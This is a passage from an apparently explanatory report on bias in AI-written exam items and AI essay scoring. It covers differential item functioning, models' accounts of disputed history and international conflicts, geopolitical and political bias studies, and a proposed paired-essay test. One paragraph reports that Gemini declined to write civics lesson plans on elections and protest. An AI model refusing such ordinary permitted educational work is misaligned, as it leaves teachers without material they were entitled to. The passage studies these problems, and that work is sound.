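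This is reassuring only about differences between boys and girls, the only groups the analysis compared. Pupils reported how many books they had at home, a rough measure of family background, but the analysis did not use this information. The study also excluded non-native speakers. It therefore can't show whether the items had faults like the one in the concert question, which would create a gap between people from different countries or cultures. The criteria that ten teachers used to rate an earlier batch of items didn't cover stereotypes or cultural knowledge either.

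Even for gender, the study could detect only fairly large gaps. With about 125 boys and 125 girls per item, chance alone produces noticeable differences. The researchers also used a stricter significance threshold because they were testing so many items, which is good practice but makes smaller gaps even harder to detect.

They also observed that GPT-4o kept returning to the same subjects, including electrical conductance. If that subject does favour boys, a generated test with six questions on it would give them an advantage, even though each question is reasonable. DIF analysis would partly miss this advantage, as it would the bias in a test made up entirely of cricket items.

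Muszyński and colleagues warn that results from 2024 may not hold for later models. Newer models may well repeat themselves less, but only another trial with pupils can show whether these models' items favour one group.

### Why reading and response analysis find different faults

Items that people have carefully written and reviewed can also favour one group. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, analysed 42,176 mathematics and English items from US state tests. The item writers had followed guidelines against irrelevant knowledge, upsetting content and disrespectful portrayals, but 2.7% of the items favoured boys and 3.3% favoured girls by at least an intermediate amount.

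For items marked right or wrong, "intermediate" refers to a scale that converts the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio:

DIF value = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio)

A value of 1 in either direction means that the odds of a correct answer are about 1.5 times as high for one group as for the other. DIF counts as intermediate from that point if the value is statistically significant, and as large from a value of 1.5. The cricket item described earlier, with an odds ratio of about 2.5, would have a value of about −2.1.

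Maeda and Lu trained a model to predict DIF from an item's wording and then examined which words influenced its predictions. Words associated with an advantage for girls, such as "summarize", tended to come from writing tasks. Suppose a girl and a boy have the same total score on an English test, but the girl writes better and the boy does better on the other questions. If the test has only a few writing tasks, those tasks will show DIF. Writing is part of English, so removing them would make the test worse. The electricity items may be similar, since electricity is part of school science.

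More suspiciously, names such as "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to go with an advantage for White students, though a name has nothing to do with mathematics or grammar. But Maeda and Lu point out that these are correlations, so replacing a name might not close the gap.

Reviewers are unlikely to predict such gaps from reading an inoffensive item, because the gaps depend on what different groups of students happen to know. In a study summarised by Duolingo, which runs an online English test, Church, Belzak and colleagues asked whether trained reviewers could identify items with DIF. The reviewers detected gaps between genders more easily than gaps between nationalities, probably because people are more aware of gender issues. This is a drawback for an international English test, where an item like the concert question mainly divides people by where they live.

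Conversely, a question can contain an obvious stereotype and show no DIF. A student from a Pakistani family may find the question about cousin marriages in a Pakistani village insulting and still answer it correctly, because the genetics is familiar. DIF analysis uses only the answers, so it wouldn't detect the problem. Even if the insult hurt the student's performance on the rest of the test, the analysis could miss the harm, because the total score would fall too. A reviewer can reject the question without any evidence about scores, because an exam shouldn't insult the people taking it.

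For small groups, reading the items may be the only way to check them. Maeda and Lu required at least 100 students from each group before they calculated differential item functioning (DIF) for an item. Even with this low minimum, only 4,682 of their 42,180 items had enough Native American students for a comparison with White students. For the other 89%, they could not use response data to tell whether the items put Native American students at a disadvantage.

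A newly generated item has no response data for any group. A testing organisation that uses a model to save money may also be tempted to cut field testing. It would then rely entirely on reviewers and automatic filters to find the background-knowledge problems that the ETS filters most often missed.

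## Disputed history and international conflict in generated material

A history item can have a bad answer key even if it is free of stereotypes and needs no special background knowledge, because the key may accept only one account of a disputed event. Four recent experiments tested how models describe wars, atrocities and disputes between countries. None had a model write or score an exam item, so they show only what kind of account a model is likely to start from.

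### How a key turns an account into a mark

Suppose a teacher asks a model for a short-answer item on the First World War. The model writes a two-mark question, "Explain one cause of the outbreak of war in 1914." Its answer key gives both marks for saying that Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and zero for any other cause.

One student gets zero for writing, "Russia mobilised its army to help Serbia. Germany was afraid of fighting Russia and France at once, so it declared war." Historians argue about how much weight Russia's mobilisation deserves, but they accept that it helped to bring about the war.

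Suppose 100 students answer. Sixty name German support for Austria-Hungary, 30 name Russian mobilisation, and 10 name Hitler's invasion of Poland, which began the Second World War. If a human rater and a model judge both follow the key, they will agree on every answer and get a perfect QWK of 1, but both will misgrade the 30 students who named Russian mobilisation.

A historian then rewrites the key to accept German support, Russian mobilisation, Austria-Hungary's decision to attack Serbia, or the alliances that drew in other powers, as long as the student explains how the cause led to war. Ninety students get full marks, and the ten who wrote about Hitler still get zero. The original scores have a QWK of only 0.29 with the new ones, although the scorer applied the original key correctly.

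The one-cause key can also create a gap between schools. Suppose the 100 students come from two schools, and school B's textbook covers Russia more than school A's does.

| | German support | Russian mobilisation | Wrong answer | Average mark, one-cause key | Average mark, broader key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 40 | 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| School B | 20 | 25 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Telling a model judge to accept "any reasonable cause" can bring back the original bias, because the model's own account of the war then determines what counts as reasonable. A list of acceptable causes written by someone who knows the subject is safer. The teacher could also change the question to "According to the passage, what caused the war?" That makes an answer key with only one cause fair, but any slant in the passage remains.

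### Four faults to look for

In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and spread radiation across the Urals. The authorities evacuated contaminated villages but played down the accident and dismissed reports of radiation as rumours. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) includes this disaster in its experiment. A short source text about the disaster could go wrong in four ways. The false statement in the table comes from a model's answer in the experiment, and the other examples are invented.

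| Fault | What the source text might contain |
|---|---|
| False statement | A dam burst and flooded nearby villages. |
| Omission | An explosion damaged a storage tank. (Nothing about radiation or the evacuation.) |
| One-sided wording | The radiation leak was a cruel setback for the devoted scientists defending their country. |
| False balance | Some people believe the explosion spread radiation, while others consider this a rumour. |

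Checking each sentence for accuracy will catch the false statement about the dam but not the omission, because the sentence about the storage tank is true. To find an omission, a reviewer needs a list of what the text should include.

The broader key for the First World War accepts more than one view of the war's causes because informed people weigh the same evidence differently. It is easy to confuse with false balance, which also presents more than one view, but of a settled fact. For example, the Kyshtym explosion did spread radiation, so a key that gave marks for "it was only a rumour" would be wrong.

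### Comparing models with a factual account

Ortu and colleagues built a dataset called HistoricalMisinfo from 500 events in 45 countries and regions. For each event they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one, meaning a documented distortion promoted by a government or political movement. They asked five models for 11 kinds of text about each event, including a school textbook chapter, a museum label and a fact check. They used the majority vote of three model judges to determine whether each answer matched the factual account.

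With neutral requests, the failure rate ranged from 10.6% of answers (Grok-3-mini) to 31.6% (Mistral 7B). Few failures presented the revisionist account as true. Even for Mistral, the worst model, these made up about 1% of all answers. Omission or euphemism was the most common fault for several models, including GPT-4.1-mini, for which it made up 54.5% of failures. Grok-3-mini's failures more often involved false balance.

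Textbook chapters were among the most accurate formats, and museum labels and social media posts were among the least accurate. The textbook result is only partly reassuring for exams, because those requests asked for 700 to 1,000 words with references, while a source text in an exam is often closer in length to a museum label. Ortu and colleagues suggest that short formats lead models to leave things out.

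When a request pushed for the revisionist account, for example by asking the model to defend a country against false accusations, 81% to 97% of answers failed. Some of these failures are ordinary instruction-following, since the request was for one-sided writing, but they still mean that a teacher or ministry that wants a slanted exam item will probably get one. All five models are small or medium-sized, and much stronger models have since appeared, so the exact rates may be out of date.

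The factual accounts in the experiment work like an answer key and deserve the same scrutiny. Ortu and colleagues wrote them without professional historians, mainly from English-language or Western academic sources. This probably matters little for the Holocaust, which is in the dataset, but it matters more where an account also explains why events happened. The researchers say that their accounts are not definitive, yet their instructions to the model judges label one account "ground truth" and the other "disinformation".

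Under a sensible safeguard in the instructions, the judges should accept other plausible explanations where scholars debate the mechanism behind an event, unless those explanations support the propaganda or excuse the perpetrator. This resembles the broader key for the First World War, except that a model decides which explanations are plausible.

The debate task is harder to defend because it required one paragraph supporting a disputed claim and one opposing it, while the model judges were told to fail answers that did not leave the reader with the factual account. A model could therefore follow the request exactly and still fail, so some of the false balance comes from the task itself.

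Five graduate students in language processing also rated 30 of the answers. Their majority verdict matched the model judges' verdict 86% of the time, which supports the overall failure rates. The judges agreed less about the type of fault, giving exactly the same rating in only 59% of comparisons, so the split between omission and false balance is rough.

Failure rates also varied by country. Among countries with at least 50 events, Guinea had the highest rate at 38%, compared with 11% for Germany. A shortage of good English-language sources on Guinea may be one reason. Developers should check generated items on thinly documented countries especially carefully.

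### Choosing between two national versions

Many disputes don't have one factual account and one distortion. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, collected 109 events involving two of four powers: the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union. For each event they gave models a neutral description and a statement of each country's position. The model had to choose one position, call both equally correct or call both wrong. These are the results for events between the United States and China, when the statements did not say whose position they were:

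| Model (developer's country) | US version | Chinese version | Equally correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini and GigaChat-Max clearly preferred the US version of disputed events. GigaChat-Max chose the US version over the Soviet one 64% of the time, even though its developer is Russian. For events between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the US version in 34 of 42 answers (81%), and in 35 when asked to be unbiased. However, those answers cover only 14 events, which each model judged three times.

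Salnikov and colleagues had no correct answers to compare these choices with. They treat a strong preference for one country as bias, but an even split is not necessarily right. If the evidence supports the US position in most of these events, a careful historian would also choose it most of the time. One side's statement may also be better argued, because the researchers wrote some of the descriptions and positions with the help of language models and then reviewed them. Having historians rate the evidence for each position would help separate bias from good judgement.

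The researchers also tested whether the models were reacting to country names. When the prompt named the country behind each position, GigaChat-Max's choice of the US version fell from 71% to 14%, and it rated both positions equally correct 62% of the time. When the names were attached to the wrong positions, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Qwen rejected both positions much more often. That could be a reaction to the names or a sensible response to a mismatch, such as a Chinese argument with an American label.

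Telling the models to answer as a Chinese patriot had a much larger effect than any of these changes. All four then chose the Chinese version at least 92% of the time.

The language of a request can also affect the answer. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that models' positions on historical claims differed between Romanian, Hungarian and Russian, changed with the format of the question, and varied even when the request was identical. Two schools could therefore ask the same model for the same item and get different answer keys. A developer can generate the key several times, in more than one language. If the keys disagree, the subject may be contested, and someone who knows it should write the key.

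### Swapping the countries in an invented conflict

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses invented events, which avoids having to choose a correct account of real ones. In one scenario, an army bombs an apartment building in 2028 to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 civilians die. The scenario has two versions, which are identical except that Russia bombs Ukrainian civilians in one and Ukraine bombs Russian civilians in the other.

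The researchers gave each of seven models 800 such pairs. The models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or argue for one of the two sides. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers in each pair for differences in wording, severity, arguments, legal standards and blame, and scored their inconsistency from 0 to 15.

The researchers tested whether the models treated both countries in a pair equally. To measure normal inconsistency, they also used fictional countries and pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models were 0.5 to 2.1 points less consistent when the countries were in real conflict or tension. On average, inconsistency increased most in the wording.

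These differences are modest. The average inconsistency for the conflict scenarios was 2.54 when the researchers only reworded the opening sentence and 3.78 when they swapped the countries. About two thirds of the measured inconsistency therefore appeared without any change of country.

Some of the rest came from models rejecting the scenario for only one country. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22% of the conflict pairs, for instance by objecting that the events were not real. This may reflect what the model learned about the countries more than sympathy for one of them, but a student who asked for help with the other version would still get a more useful answer.

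The judge rated the models' answers as favouring Ukraine over Russia in 176 pairs and Russia over Ukraine in 28. South Korea had a similar advantage over North Korea. Bias in the judge may have contributed, because several of these preferences shrank when the researchers hid the country names from it. The total inconsistency scores hardly changed, so they are more reliable than the counts of which country the answers favoured.

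Equal treatment is a good standard for an invented case in a law or politics exam. A developer can test for it by swapping the countries, having the model write the answer key again and looking for differences. Equal treatment is not enough, because a model that called every bombing a "security operation" would pass this test. It also does not suit real history, where countries have done different things and describing an invader and the country it invaded in the same terms would be false balance.

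### Do models favour their home countries?

In *Do language models favor their home countries?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked four models to rate countries and world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, but it rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi and gave its highest country ratings to Taiwan and Japan. Mistral, a French model, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher when the questions were in Chinese.

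These results and GigaChat-Max's preference for the US version of events don't support a simple rule that models favour the country where they were made. But in Bladon and Bent's experiment, post-training usually moved models towards their developer's country or region. The direction of a bias apparently depends on the model, the language and the task, so a developer cannot predict it from where the model was made.

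A favourability rating has no correct answer, so Chang and colleagues could only compare models with one another. Their second experiment had a firmer reference because it used statements about leaders that fact-checking websites had investigated. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to view a leader, then asked how much the models agreed with each statement. A more favourable setting raised both models' agreement with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears. The effect on hostile falsehoods was weaker and less consistent.

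Not every statement suits a true-or-false test. For example, the claim that Joe Biden is the most competent president at international relations is partly an opinion. The researchers also instructed the models to hold the favourable views, so the models may have been role-playing. The experiment shows that an instruction to admire a leader can affect a model's judgement of facts, but it does not show that a model's ordinary preferences have the same effect.

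### Evidence from lesson plans

Direct evidence from teaching material is scarcer, and most of it concerns omission. For *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot write 310 lesson plans in August 2024, covering the 53 topics in the Massachusetts civics curriculum for eighth-graders (about 13 years old). The researchers kept their requests short because most of the ten history teachers they consulted said they would write broad ones.

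The researchers sorted the 2,230 activities in these plans by the kind of thinking they required. Almost half involved only recalling or receiving information, and 10% involved analysing, evaluating or creating something. The researchers found no specific content about civil rights, voting rights or the experiences of marginalised groups in 94% of the activities.

That figure overstates the problem because it counts individual activities, and a lesson has several. A warm-up quiz on the branches of government, for example, wouldn't be expected to cover civil rights. Counted by lesson, 23% of Copilot's plans and 27% of Gemini's had some multicultural content, according to Education Week (2025). Trust told the magazine that even these figures may be too high for other states, because the content appeared almost only where the Massachusetts curriculum asked for it. The study also had no human-written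 plans for comparison, though Trust and colleagues cite similar gaps in lesson plans that teachers sell online.

The individual omissions are more convincing than the percentages. One ChatGPT plan on civil rights and equal protection for "Race, Gender, and Disability" named no activists for women's or disability rights and left out the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Plans on the rights of citizens did not explain when Black Americans, Indigenous people and women gained citizenship. If a teacher used such a plan to write a test, an answer key listing the important civil rights laws could easily omit the disability law too, though Trust and colleagues did not test this.

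Gemini produced no plans for seven topics, including some on elections and political protest. For elections, it returned a message that it could not help with the subject at the time. Teachers can easily notice a refusal, but they may not realise that a finished plan has left something out.

The clearest examples of false statements come from accounts of the Holocaust. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report for UNESCO, describes how Google's chatbot Bard sometimes invented eyewitness testimony about lesser-known events. ChatGPT invented a campaign in which the Nazis drowned Jews in rivers and lakes, according to *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory*, an announcement from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance. The UNESCO report collects incidents from older systems and does not measure how often they occurred, so it cannot show how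 common such inventions are now.

Makhortykh also warns that AI systems concentrate on the best-known parts of the Holocaust and neglect the rest. This omission can lead to fabrication when a teacher notices that lesser-known events are missing and asks a model for a source text on one of them, because these are the events for which Bard invented witnesses. Students often have to judge a witness's reliability in history exams. If the testimony is fake, even a student who answers well has learned something false, so the teacher should find every quoted witness in an archive or a published collection before using the item.

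## Political and moral statements scored by models

Suppose two students write equally good essays on a mill strike, one arguing that the workers were right to stop work and the other that they were wrong. A fair scorer gives both the same mark. Asking a model for its opinion of the strike is a poor way to predict its scores, because it may answer that the matter is debatable and still score one essay higher.

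Two experiments from 2025 come close to testing this, though neither used student essays. In one, models judged short arguments on divisive questions, and in the other, they rated their agreement with political statements.

### The same models as answerer, judge and debater

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) built the No-Consensus Benchmark, a set of about 900 questions that each have two defensible answers. The questions come from ten datasets and cover moral dilemmas, unclear causes, ambiguous language, unsolved scientific problems, matters of taste, public controversies and social norms. One question asks whether doctors should perform a procedure that will paralyse one patient but save four others from paralysis. When a dataset included people's votes, the researchers generally kept only questions where no more than 70% chose the same answer.

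They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, all of them now old, in three roles:

- As an answerer, the model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
- As a judge, it assessed two texts of up to 100 words, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model. It either scored each text separately from 0 to 10, or compared the two and chose a winner or a tie.
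- As a debater, it argued one side for three rounds against another copy of itself. A third copy then chose a winner or a tie.

The researchers counted a response as neutral if the model called the question debatable, gave both texts the same score or declared a tie. Averaging their results for the five models gives these rates of neutrality:

| | Answering | Scoring texts separately | Judging a debate | Comparing two texts |
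|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten datasets | 70% | 39% | 33% | 6% |
| Public controversies (from ProCon.org) | 95% | 26% | 32% | 7% |
| Moral dilemmas (from the MoCa dataset) | 65% | 35% | 22% | 12% |

The public controversies are the most similar to essay topics. The models almost always classified these questions as debatable but gave the two sides equal scores only about a quarter of the time, a sharper contrast than for the other topics.

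Results also differed greatly depending on whether the judge scored the texts separately or compared them side by side. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave both sides the same score 61% of the time when scoring them separately, but declared a tie only 6% of the time when comparing them. The gap was also larger in side-by-side comparisons in the dialect experiments described earlier. For essays on contested subjects, scoring each one separately looks safer than ranking them.

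Even the answering models' high neutrality depended on their instructions. When Radharapu and colleagues asked GPT-4o open questions without offering a neutral option, it often picked a side.

### Why unequal scores may not be bias

The table does not prove that model judges are partisan, because a judge can give unequal scores without favoring either side. A judge that gave every text a 7, 8 or 9 at random would give two texts the same score only a third of the time, which is not far below the 39% in the experiment. A neutrality rate counts a random one-point difference the same way as a steady preference for one side.

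One text may also be better than the other. The researchers limited the length and had another copy of the model check that neither text conceded the argument, but they did not have people check that the texts were equally good. A model might write a stronger case for the side that appears more often in its training text. A higher score for that case would then be correct, and the bias would be in the writing rather than in the scoring.

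In side-by-side comparisons, some judges tend to favour whichever text comes first. The researchers reversed the order in half of the cases, which stops this tendency from helping one side overall. Reversing the order doesn't produce ties, though, so the tendency could still partly explain why only 6% of comparisons were ties.

Random error is probably not the whole explanation, because judges that compared two texts were fairly consistent over three rounds on the questions with human votes, and their explanations show recognisable leanings. They often chose to save more lives in moral dilemmas, and they promoted vegetarianism on grounds of health and the environment. On whether children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants should be citizens, they relied on constitutional precedent. Precedent is a good answer to a question about what the law is, but a student who argues that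 the law should change has not made a mistake by disagreeing with it.

More encouragingly, the judges in the transcripts seemed to give more weight to reasoning and presentation than to the side taken, and they often declared a tie when both cases were well put. When GPT-4o judged bare one-word answers, it scored both sides very low and was extremely neutral. That fits a judge that mainly rewards argument, although a one-word answer leaves too little to score for a preference to show.

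Radharapu and colleagues also changed the debating models and found that each judge's rate of ties stayed about the same. They suggest that the judge's stance is inherent and does not depend on how persuasive the debaters are. But a steady rate of ties is weak evidence for this, because a judge could declare the same number of ties and still change which side it favors.

Most people also take sides on a moral dilemma, even when a group of 100 splits 55 to 45. But different human raters usually mark different essays, so their opinions partly cancel out across an exam. A single model judge applies the same leaning to every student, which makes even a small leaning more serious.

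### Ratings of agreement, with and without an author

The other experiment tested whether a model's rating of a text depends on who supposedly wrote it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates, climate policy and the sovereignty of Taiwan, for a total of 4,800 statements.

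All four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions. In one, the prompt named no author. In the others, it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name. Most of these attributions were false. This gave 4,800 statements × 10 conditions × 4 models = 192,000 assessments.

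When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater, and often about 95%. But the researchers had asked each model for "the right position to hold" on a topic, so the statements were mostly views that models already favour. On healthcare, for example, sample statements from all four models supported universal access. Few of the statements would match the views of a student who wants a smaller role for the state. The title of the University of Zurich's news article about the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, is based on the high agreement and therefore goes too far.

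High agreement on such statements shows that the four models express similar opinions, which is useful evidence against the idea that each one promotes the politics of its home country. It is very little evidence of how they would treat an opposing view, and a slant shared by all four would produce the same agreement.

The models' own statements diverged mainly on Taiwan. When no author was named, DeepSeek's agreement averaged 92% for its own statements on Taiwan and 56% for Grok 2's. This suggests that disagreement with a statement's content alone can sharply lower a model's rating.

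### What changed when the author had a nationality

Attributing statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. Over all topics, DeepSeek's average agreement was 6 percentage points lower than when no author was given. On politics and international relations, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for o3-mini. Mistral's fell by 5 points, which could be due to chance.

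Individual cases were more extreme. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should support the official One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of publicly funded healthcare 95% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was from the United States, because the proposal did not match the American system.

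Germani and Spitale argue that the models associate authors with the views of their government and lower the rating when an author departs from those views, rather than simply being biased against Chinese people. The examples fit this explanation well. So do the results on the war in Gaza, where DeepSeek agreed slightly more when the author was Chinese and slightly less when the author was American. If the explanation is right, a Chinese student who defends press freedom risks a lower rating for holding an unexpected opinion.

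Naming a language model as the author had much smaller effects. Attributing statements to an unspecified model lowered average agreement by less than one point in three of the four models and raised it slightly in o3-mini. Agreement shifted more on some individual topics. Mistral's agreement with statements on the origin of COVID-19 was 98% when the prompt named Mistral as the author and about 95% when it named one of the other three models.

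All of these figures measure agreement, not the quality of an argument. A history teacher can disagree completely with an essay and still give it full marks. The instruction in this experiment never mentioned evidence, logic or structure, so a model's answer of 0% may have reflected only disagreement. The experiment doesn't show whether the same model, given a rubric, would have scored the statement well or let its disagreement affect the score for evidence, as the teacher with strong views on strikes did.

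A sensible precaution is for the scoring program to send the model the essay and the rubric without the student's name, nationality or school. Labels that give a student's race or class raise the same problem in essay scoring. Removing these details takes no extra work, but the essay itself may still reveal the student's background through a phrase such as "in my country" or through grammar that suggests the writer's first language.

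The University of Zurich suggests running the same request with and without the source to see whether the label changes the result. The version of its advice published by idw, a German science news service, also recommends human review and scoring against fixed criteria: evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments. Fixed criteria are a good idea, but the experiment did not test whether they reduce the effect. The advice also includes checking the result with a second model, which is probably the weakest suggestion because the Chinese label shifted all four models' scores in the same direction.

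### How developers test for even-handedness

Developers have their own tests of political bias in what a model writes for users, and their newest models do well on them.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, which run from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative question. A model grader looks for five faults in the answers:

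- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so that figure is weak evidence of how the model handles a political essay.

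Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which a model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one to defend Democratic healthcare policy and one to defend Republican policy. A model grader scores the pair for even-handedness by checking whether the two responses are equally detailed and well supported. Three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader also records refusals and mentions of opposing views. The full test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

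In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the improvement was on humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user.

The latest reported even-handedness score is 99%, for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. It appears in The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site. The site also ran its own small test, in which a judge from another company rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts. With so few pairs, even a perfect result would be compatible with a true rate of about 92%.

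Anthropic's test depends on a model judge, so the choice of judge could affect the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But when Anthropic checked manually, it found some pairs that GPT-5 accepted as even-handed and Claude did not, although one answer was clearly more persuasive or better supported. Capable models can therefore disagree about whether two political texts are equally good, a judgment that essay scorers also have to make.

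Both companies concentrate on American politics, but *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, a release from Chalmers University of Technology (2026), reports a test on Swedish politics. Six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues, and researchers compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. No party was a clear favourite, and most models were near the middle. Grok differed significantly on migration, crime and gender.

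### Why neutral chat does not establish neutral scoring

A model that writes equally good essays for both sides of an issue may not score such essays neutrally. The results from the No-Consensus Benchmark show that a model's neutrality in one role does not carry over to another. In a chat, the model can describe both positions and leave the choice to the user. When it scores essays, it has to give each one a number, so it cannot avoid comparing them.

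The instructions also differ. Chat apps usually add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Anthropic uses its system prompt to tell Claude to treat political views even-handedly. A testing company would normally connect to the model directly and write its own instructions, which may not mention politics. The 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 is more relevant here than a figure from the app because Anthropic measured it without a system prompt, but it still measures writing, not scoring.

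Chat answers can also vary with the user, as the biology exams written from different accounts suggested. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) had 160 Americans ask ChatGPT the same election questions in their own accounts, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is a very small shift. The study did not test scoring, but a teacher who marks political essays in a personal account should still switch the memory off.

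A model that gives politically slanted chat answers may still score essays fairly, just as a teacher can give full marks to an essay they disagree with. Slanted answers are a reason to test the model's scoring, but the scoring is worth testing even when the answers are neutral.

### A test with paired essays

None of the experiments above had a model score equally good student essays on opposite sides of an issue. A school would need evidence from such a test, which is not complicated to run.

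Researchers would start with a writing task on which people disagree because of their values, such as whether the mill workers were right to strike. They would then prepare pairs of essays with opposite conclusions but the same structure, length, number of language errors and quality of evidence. A model could draft them, but it might write one side better, so trained raters would have to confirm that the essays in each pair deserve the same score. The raters should include people from both sides, because a panel made up only of strike supporters could call a pair equal when the essay in favour was weaker.

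The model judge would score every essay separately, with the usual rubric and no information about the author. For each writing task, the researchers would calculate:

viewpoint gap = (machine score for − machine score against) − (human score for − human score against)

"For" and "against" are the average scores of the essays on each side. Subtracting the human difference corrects for pairs that turned out to be slightly unequal. Here are invented results on a six-point scale:

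| Writing task | Machine difference | Human difference | Viewpoint gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the workers right to strike? | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Should voting be compulsory? | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Should schools ban phones? | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The average gap is zero, but students who support the strike lose 0.4 points and students who oppose compulsory voting lose a similar amount. The researchers therefore have to report results separately for each writing task. To test whether the judge's scores favour a political party or camp, they would also have to label each side by its politics, because "for" may be the left-wing answer to one question and the right-wing answer to another.

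Unlike a neutrality rate, this measure separates bias from random error. Random errors will give many pairs unequal marks, but the differences will cancel out over enough pairs. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of one point, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2 points. Each writing task needs that many pairs of its own, because pairs about the strike can't show whether a judge is biased on compulsory voting.

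The test would be more informative with a third essay that takes a moderate position and is as good as the other two. The Swedish results make this worthwhile, since a judge biased towards the political centre could score left and right equally but both below the moderate essay. Adding pairs of weaker essays would also help, because a judge may give high scores to excellent essays on either side but penalise missing evidence only when it is biased against the conclusion.

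### When one side has better evidence

A difference in scores on the paired-essay test does not necessarily show bias, because opposing positions are not always equally good. If one side has better evidence, its essays may deserve higher scores.

A model is right to score opposing essays differently when the question is factual. An essay arguing that vaccines cause autism has to misread or leave out the evidence, so it should lose marks if the rubric rewards accurate use of evidence. Forcing the two sides' scores to be equal would be false balance. Researchers could not write equally good essays for both sides of this question, so it does not belong in a test of whether a model favors one side.

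The objection fails when the dispute is about values. Two students can accept the same facts about vaccines and disagree about whether the state should make them compulsory, because one gives more weight to public health and the other to personal choice. Neither has to distort the facts, so scoring either student lower for their conclusion would be bias.

Many essay topics mix questions of fact with questions of value. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs would disappear and partly on how much those losses matter compared with higher pay. Marks for evidence should depend on the evidence in the essay itself, so a student who cites nothing should not earn them just for taking the better-supported side. A student on the other side can earn them by using sound evidence and answering the main objections. An exam can make this easier by supplying source texts with good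 material for both sides.

How much the wider evidence should affect a score also depends on the rubric. Some writing tasks test only whether students can organise a persuasive argument, and for these it should have little effect. If accuracy counts, subject specialists should add a list of factual errors to the rubric beforehand, just as they should list the acceptable causes in a history key.

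## Student essays scored by general language models

Researchers have had language models score thousands of real essays from schools and language tests, and compared the results with human scores for different groups of students. A larger error for one group is a warning sign, but it does not show what the model responded to. To identify the cause, some researchers changed the style of an answer but kept its content, while others changed only the description of the student.

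All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since surpassed them, so the exact sizes of the gaps may have changed.

### GPT-4o and the PERSUADE essays

Much of this research uses PERSUADE, a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12 (about 11 to 18 years old). The essays cover 15 writing tasks, including one on whether students should be allowed to use phones at school. Trained raters gave each essay a single score from 1 to 6. The collection also records details such as each student's gender, race and first language, so researchers can compare a model's errors across groups.

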